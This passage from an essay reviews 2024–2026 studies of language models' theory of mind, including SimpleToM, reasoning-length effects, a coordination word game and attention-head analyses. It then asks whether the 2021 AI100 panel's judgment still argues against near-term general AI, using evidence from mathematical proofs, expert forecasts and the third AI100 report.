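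### Mary and the mouldy crisps

A language model can identify what somebody believes but fail to use that belief to predict or judge their behaviour. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SimpleToM* with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked models whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying would be reasonable. Mary can't see into the can, so the correct answers are that she is unaware, she will pay, and paying is reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

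| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score of 15% is much worse than guessing. GPT-4o consistently judged Mary as though she knew about the mould, even though it could say that she didn't. GPT-5 did worse than the older o1-preview on both behaviour and judgment, so newer models have not steadily closed the gap.

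The judgment question is a little ambiguous. "Reasonable" could mean sensible given what Mary knows or sensible given the facts, and buying mouldy crisps is sensible only in the first sense. The behaviour question doesn't have this ambiguity, so GPT-5's score of 64.4% on it is the more worrying result.

The models don't seem to bring the belief to mind on their own, whereas a person buying lunch next to Mary would need no reminder. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about awareness, its behaviour score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% and its judgment score from 24.9% to 84.1%. Telling it to think step by step helped much less. Even with the reminder, GPT-4o scored only 42.2% on judgment.

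### Does more reasoning help?

Two studies from early 2026 seem to disagree about models that reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini classic tests and newly written altered versions in Ullman's style. The models were close to perfect on the classic tests and passed most of the altered ones. Claude did better on the altered tests with its reasoning switched on.

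They still mostly failed on two alterations, one with transparent containers and one where the object sits on something instead of inside it. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu should be able to see the flower after coming home. Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. Ullman had found the same mistake three years earlier. However, each alteration had only two questions, and Adu might arguably walk to the chest out of habit.

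In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), Gong, Li and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reasoning across three benchmarks. On HiToM, whose questions involve up to four levels of beliefs about beliefs, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. The researchers concluded that long deliberation hurts social reasoning.

Some of the "collapse" may have occurred because models reached a length limit before they could answer. Where they could, the researchers limited each response to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 8,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Qwen3-8B improved from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers made it stop thinking after 1,500 tokens and answer, which fits this explanation too.

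### Choosing the same word as a partner

Most of these tests have a reader judging characters in a story. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had models play a game in pairs instead. Each player has a profession and sees the same four words, and both must pick the same word without communicating. Suppose one player is a baker, the other is a chemist, and the words are *bread*, *test tube*, *mixture* and *time* (a made-up example). The best choice depends on who knows what:

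- If both know each other's profession, they should pick *mixture*, which suits them both.
- If only the baker knows the other's profession, the baker should pick *test tube*, because the chemist has no reason to think of baking.
- If neither knows, both should ignore their own profession and pick the neutral word, *time*.

Both players' prompts state exactly who knows what. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated as expected in nearly every game of the first two kinds. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other 13 models coordinated as expected in only about 20–30% of games, usually because the better-informed player didn't account for what its partner didn't know. When neither player knew anything, almost all the models failed, and even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew.

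Most of those other models were small, with 1 to 31 billion parameters, so their failures are weak evidence about the leading systems. Gemini's success is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Rocca and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the scenarios.

None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unclear whether GPT-5's weaknesses have survived.

### What does passing show?

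Some researchers think that matching human answers is enough to credit a language model with a theory of mind. Kosinski's best argument is that nobody can observe another person's mind directly, so people judge by behaviour that others have minds. The usual objection is that a language model only follows rules. Kosinski answers with a thought experiment in which tiny rooms replace the neurons of a Chinese speaker's brain, and an operator in each room follows written instructions. No operator understands Chinese, but if the system still works exactly like the original brain, it would be odd to deny that the system does. By the same reasoning, the simplicity of a model's parts doesn't show that the model lacks a theory of mind. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) likewise argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that calling models "just next-token predictors"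 needs more justification than it usually gets.

Ullman also thinks it matters how an answer is produced. A person who wishes you a nice day may be acting kindly, but a recorded message with the same words is not. The same test can therefore be good evidence about a child but poor evidence about a model that has read vastly more text, including many false-belief stories. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) draw a similar caution from animal research. They want scientists to first rule out simpler explanations, such as pattern recognition or explicit training on these tasks, by using tests whose whole structure is unfamiliar.

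Researchers can now directly examine how language models track beliefs, at least in smaller models. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, mainly in the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. They ran the model on two nearly identical stories, copied one head's output from the first run into the second, and measured how much the answer changed. Heads in the middle layers signalled whether a character's belief no longer matched reality. Later heads used that signal to retrieve either the object's old location or its new one.

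Much the same middle heads did this for outdated photographs and Python code. In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list, so `b` keeps its old contents when `a` changes, much as John remembers the cat in the basket. With `b = a`, both names refer to one list, so `b` changes too. Sahin and colleagues could push the model towards a false-belief answer about as well with a signal taken from the photograph stories as with one from the belief stories.

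This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model merely remembers how such stories end, since the code has no story. But it also differs from what neuroscientists have found in people, who have a brain region that responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Someone who thinks a theory of mind requires the same kind of computation as in humans can therefore argue that Qwen2.5 lacks one, although the researchers leave open that it also has some mechanism specific to beliefs. That requirement seems too strict, because the main demand of a false-belief task is to keep someone's picture of the world separate from the world, and a general mechanism can do that reliably.

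A more practical standard is whether a model can adapt to a real partner. The argument for it is that people use theory of mind to deal with each other, and nobody in a conversation stops to ask them which belief is relevant. *SimpleToM* shows how much such a prompt can matter. But a model can fail to use an ability it has, as Claude's improvement after a reminder suggests. The word game doesn't settle this, because its players choose once and can't revise their view of each other. The better test would be a long task with a person who is sometimes vague or mistaken, or who changes their mind.

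## Does the panel's judgment still count against claims that general AI is near?

The 2021 judgment now counts for little against claims that general AI is near. The panel described what the machines of that time could not do but only hinted at how fast researchers could overcome those limits. Its clearest hint, about the future of deep learning, turned out to be wrong. The things recent systems still do badly are better reasons for doubt.

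### From missing abilities to distance

Anyone who wants to use the report against a short forecast needs an argument roughly like this:

1. General intelligence requires certain abilities, such as common sense, causal understanding and analogy.
2. AI systems lack those abilities.
3. Supplying them will take decades of work, or methods that nobody has invented yet.
4. So general AI is not near.

The panel asserted the first two claims. It came closest to the third when it predicted that robust generalisation would likely require symbolic reasoning, but it never estimated how long that would take. Needing a new method doesn't necessarily mean a long wait. Google researchers introduced the transformer, then a new method, in 2017, and GPT-3 used it three years later.

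The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems that scaling supposedly can't solve: hierarchical planning (breaking a big goal into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. On this view, the time until AGI is the time needed to solve all six, which is hard to predict because progress in basic science is unpredictable.

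A long list makes delay more likely. Suppose researchers have a 90% chance of solving each of the six problems within ten years (an invented figure). If the problems are independent, the chance of solving all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. But they probably aren't independent, and if one advance solved all six, the chance would be 90%. If nobody can predict how long the problems will take, we should be very uncertain about when AGI will arrive, rather than confident that it is far off. The essay's claim that language models have made *no* progress on any of the six is also hard to reconcile with ARC-AGI-3, where the best score on unfamiliar games rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within six months.

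### The forecast about deep learning

In SQ12, the AI100 panel considered whether "building in how we think" works as an engineering strategy in the long run. Engineers can write specialised algorithms for each problem or use a general method that learns from data. In its summary, the panel wrote that general methods had won in the 2010s, thanks to big data and faster processors, but were now running into limits. The limits it named were available computation, model size, sustainability, the supply of data, brittleness and "a lack of semantics". It wrote that the "recent dominance of deep learning may be coming to an end" and that researchers would likely need hand-coded, special-purpose methods as well as general ones.

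The word "may" leaves some room, but developments over the next five years counted against the claim. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that the third AI100 panel credits the chief advances in generative AI since 2021 to scaling, meaning ever more computing power and data. Iyad Rahwan, who sat on that panel, made the point more strongly in hpd's interview *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden* (2026), saying that researchers used to think smarter machines would require new scientific insights and then found that they only had to scale up the ideas they had.

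That is a little too simple, since training models to reason at length before answering was a real change of method. But the change was within deep learning and didn't bring back hand-coded components.

A defender of the 2021 panel could reply that today's systems are already partly hybrid, combining neural networks with symbolic programs. GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to model the guards in an ARC-AGI-3 game. Several of the famous AI proofs of 2026 were written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A neural network proposes the steps, and a symbolic program written by people checks each one by explicit logic.

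This is a fair defence of SQ3, which called for combining symbolic and statistical reasoning, but a weaker one of SQ12. Lean is a general tool that models learned to use much as mathematicians do, and nobody had to build mathematical insight into the network by hand.

Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, also suggest that hand-built parts can become unnecessary. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with two specialised systems that produced formal proofs. One system included a hand-built geometry engine, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The newer system worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit.

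### Mathematics and the other grand challenges

An Olympiad gold medal was one of the open challenges in SQ3. A system had to work within a contestant's time limit and produce solutions that an automated theorem prover could check in ten minutes. Deep Think didn't meet the second requirement, because people graded its proofs, but that hardly matters now that AI systems write far longer proofs in Lean.

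SQ3 set a higher bar for mathematical discovery, a challenge the computer scientist Raj Reddy had posed in 1988. In a footnote, the AI100 panel described the open problem as generating "a novel interesting mathematical conjecture" and proving it "in a way humans understand".

AI systems have far exceeded what the panel asked for in proofs. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Lean community certified the proof the next day. Alpöge had guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in remarks that Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. On 24 November OpenAI published an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of high-dimensional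 shapes.

Human understanding has lagged behind. The Riemann proof was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read in full, though a 76,000-line version followed within a week. That month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees (sets of links that connect a whole network with the least total weight) and wrote that AI had generated the main ideas. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that the three researchers' part was to verify, simplify and clarify. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected that solutions are only a proxy for understanding.

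As for conjectures, these results all answer questions that people had asked, so they don't show how well AI chooses what to ask. That evidence is also missing for SQ3's "AI Scientist" challenge, which Hiroaki Kitano, a member of the 2021 panel, had proposed in 2016. It calls for systems that, by 2050, make Nobel-worthy discoveries and choose their own research goals. Smith lists the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry among the third panel's evidence that AI is transforming science. Those prizes went to people for developing or using AI methods, so they show that AI is a powerful tool for science but not that it can run a research programme.

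The proofs are very strong evidence that deep learning was not near its limits in 2021. They are less clearly evidence of progress towards *general* intelligence, because mathematics may suit AI unusually well. A proof checker can immediately show whether a system is right, and can do so millions of times. No comparable tool exists for judging whether a plan is sensible or a colleague has misunderstood. Stanford HAI notes that models still could not reliably tell the time in the period when one of them won Olympiad gold.

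SQ3 also includes a test that is closer to everyday flexibility. In 2012 Barbara Grosz, a pioneer of communication between people and computers, suggested testing whether an AI system could work on a human team for a long time, in uncertain and changing conditions, without its teammates noticing that it isn't human. The system only has to avoid baffling its teammates, not pretend to be a person. Passing this test would be better evidence of common sense than proving another famous theorem.

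### Does general AI need a body?

Whether the panel was right about the need for tighter coupling to the physical world depends on what counts as coupling.

- **A robot body.** If this is what the panel meant, the prediction has failed across a wide range of intellectual work. The models that proved theorems and learned unfamiliar games from scratch did not do it by moving about in the world.
- **Images and video.** The leading models already train on these, so they meet the condition, and it gives no reason to think that general AI is far away.
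- **Acting and seeing what happens.** Models that run code or play games do this, though mostly in software. Again they meet the condition, unless software doesn't count as physical.

The condition is therefore either wrong about much intellectual work or no longer an obstacle. It could still hold for tasks that involve handling objects. RoboCup, another of SQ3's challenges, aims for a robot team that can beat the World Cup champions at football by 2050. When the panel wrote, the best robot teams could occasionally score against researchers in ordinary clothes. A theorem prover doesn't help robots play football. A definition of general intelligence that includes physical skill could keep general AI distant for longer than one that covers only office work.

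### Claims that general AI has arrived

Some researchers think general AI is no longer distant. Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft made the first prominent case for this in March 2023, in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They tested an early version of GPT-4 on tasks from many fields and concluded that one could reasonably see it as an early, incomplete form of AGI. In one test, they asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book and resting the laptop on top. This answer showed the kind of unwritten physical knowledge that the 2021 panel had said machines lacked.

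Marcus and other critics objected that this was hardly science. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4 had reasoned its way to an answer or seen a similar one in training. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged large gaps in GPT-4's abilities, especially in planning, and thought going further might require something beyond predicting the next word. The optimists of 2023 therefore shared some of the panel's doubts about method but still thought AGI was much closer.

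A survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had 475 respondents, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only one route to AGI and gave no date, so the result isn't a forecast that AGI is far off. Somebody who expected a new method to work within five years could also have answered "very unlikely".

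Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks went furthest, arguing in a February 2026 *Nature* comment that language models already have general intelligence. They challenged the list of required abilities, arguing that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field or human-like inner workings. They also pointed out that no person is good at everything.

Critics do often hold machines to a standard that people would fail, but people meet the 2021 panel's standard, which was the flexibility and adaptability of human intelligence. An ordinary person can start an unfamiliar job and become useful at it within months, mostly by watching, asking and remembering. Whether a model can do this is an empirical question that can't be settled by loosening the definition of general intelligence.

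### What the forecasters expect

Surveys supply the dates that the panel left out, although each asks about a different milestone.

| Forecasters | Survey | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers (AI Impacts) | 2022 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by about 2060 |
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2050 |
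| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2047 |

The 2026 figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. LEAP defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The forecast is for the year when more than half of LEAP's members will agree that such a system exists.

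The experts' median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Multiplying the medians (0.8 × 0.5) gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The chance by 2039 is about 20%, because the experts put a quarter of the conditional probability before then. By 2060 it is a little over 50%, about the same as in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, even though LEAP's milestone leaves out physical work and should be easier. The two surveys asked different people, so the similar figures don't show that experts' views stayed the same. AI Impacts' next survey, in 2023, gave an earlier date of 2047.

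Such forecasts may be too slow. LEAP also asked about METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks, in hours of human expert work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

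Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern when scoring forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances those leaders expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025, which some readers had dismissed as hype, also underestimated progress.

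Eighteen months is a short period, and people who underestimate progress on software tasks may still be right about how long it takes to outperform professionals in *every* office occupation. The errors are a reason to move LEAP's dates somewhat earlier, but they don't show by how much.

### The third AI100 panel

On 10 November 2026, the third panel published its answers to the standing questions as *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired the 12-member panel. Toby Walsh sat on both this panel and the 2021 one.

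The panel did not mention general intelligence or common sense in any of its 12 key takeaways. But Wooldridge said that "powerful general purpose AI tools" had gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021, according to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). "General purpose" is a useful middle category between the 2021 panel's narrow and general AI.

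According to Constantin's account, the new panel thinks that high-quality data is running short and that computing power for frontier models costs too much, so it expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. The 2021 panel also named data and computing power as limits, but scaling drove most of the progress over the next five years. The new warning may still be right, though that history is a reason to give it less weight. The 2021 panel expected hand-coded components to be the remedy, whereas the new panel expects better algorithms and longer reasoning, which are improvements to learned, general methods.

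The panel's economic evidence is a stronger reason for caution. The panel found no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, and wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way". If AI systems could already do most office work better than good professionals, we would expect to see some effect in these figures. But companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, so the lack of an effect is better evidence about the systems of 2024 and 2025 than about those of late 2026.

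The new panel concluded that few people had predicted where AI would be and that, if the pace continues, the next five years should be just as surprising. In hpd's interview, Rahwan said that the 2021 report had been very positive about the potential for rapid progress but had missed the "ChatGPT moment", which he attributed partly to the surprising power of scaling. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), a notice for a talk by Wooldridge, raises the question of why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

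One likely answer is in SQ3. The 2021 panel knew about the power law for scaling but doubted that lower prediction error would lead to the abilities it cared about.
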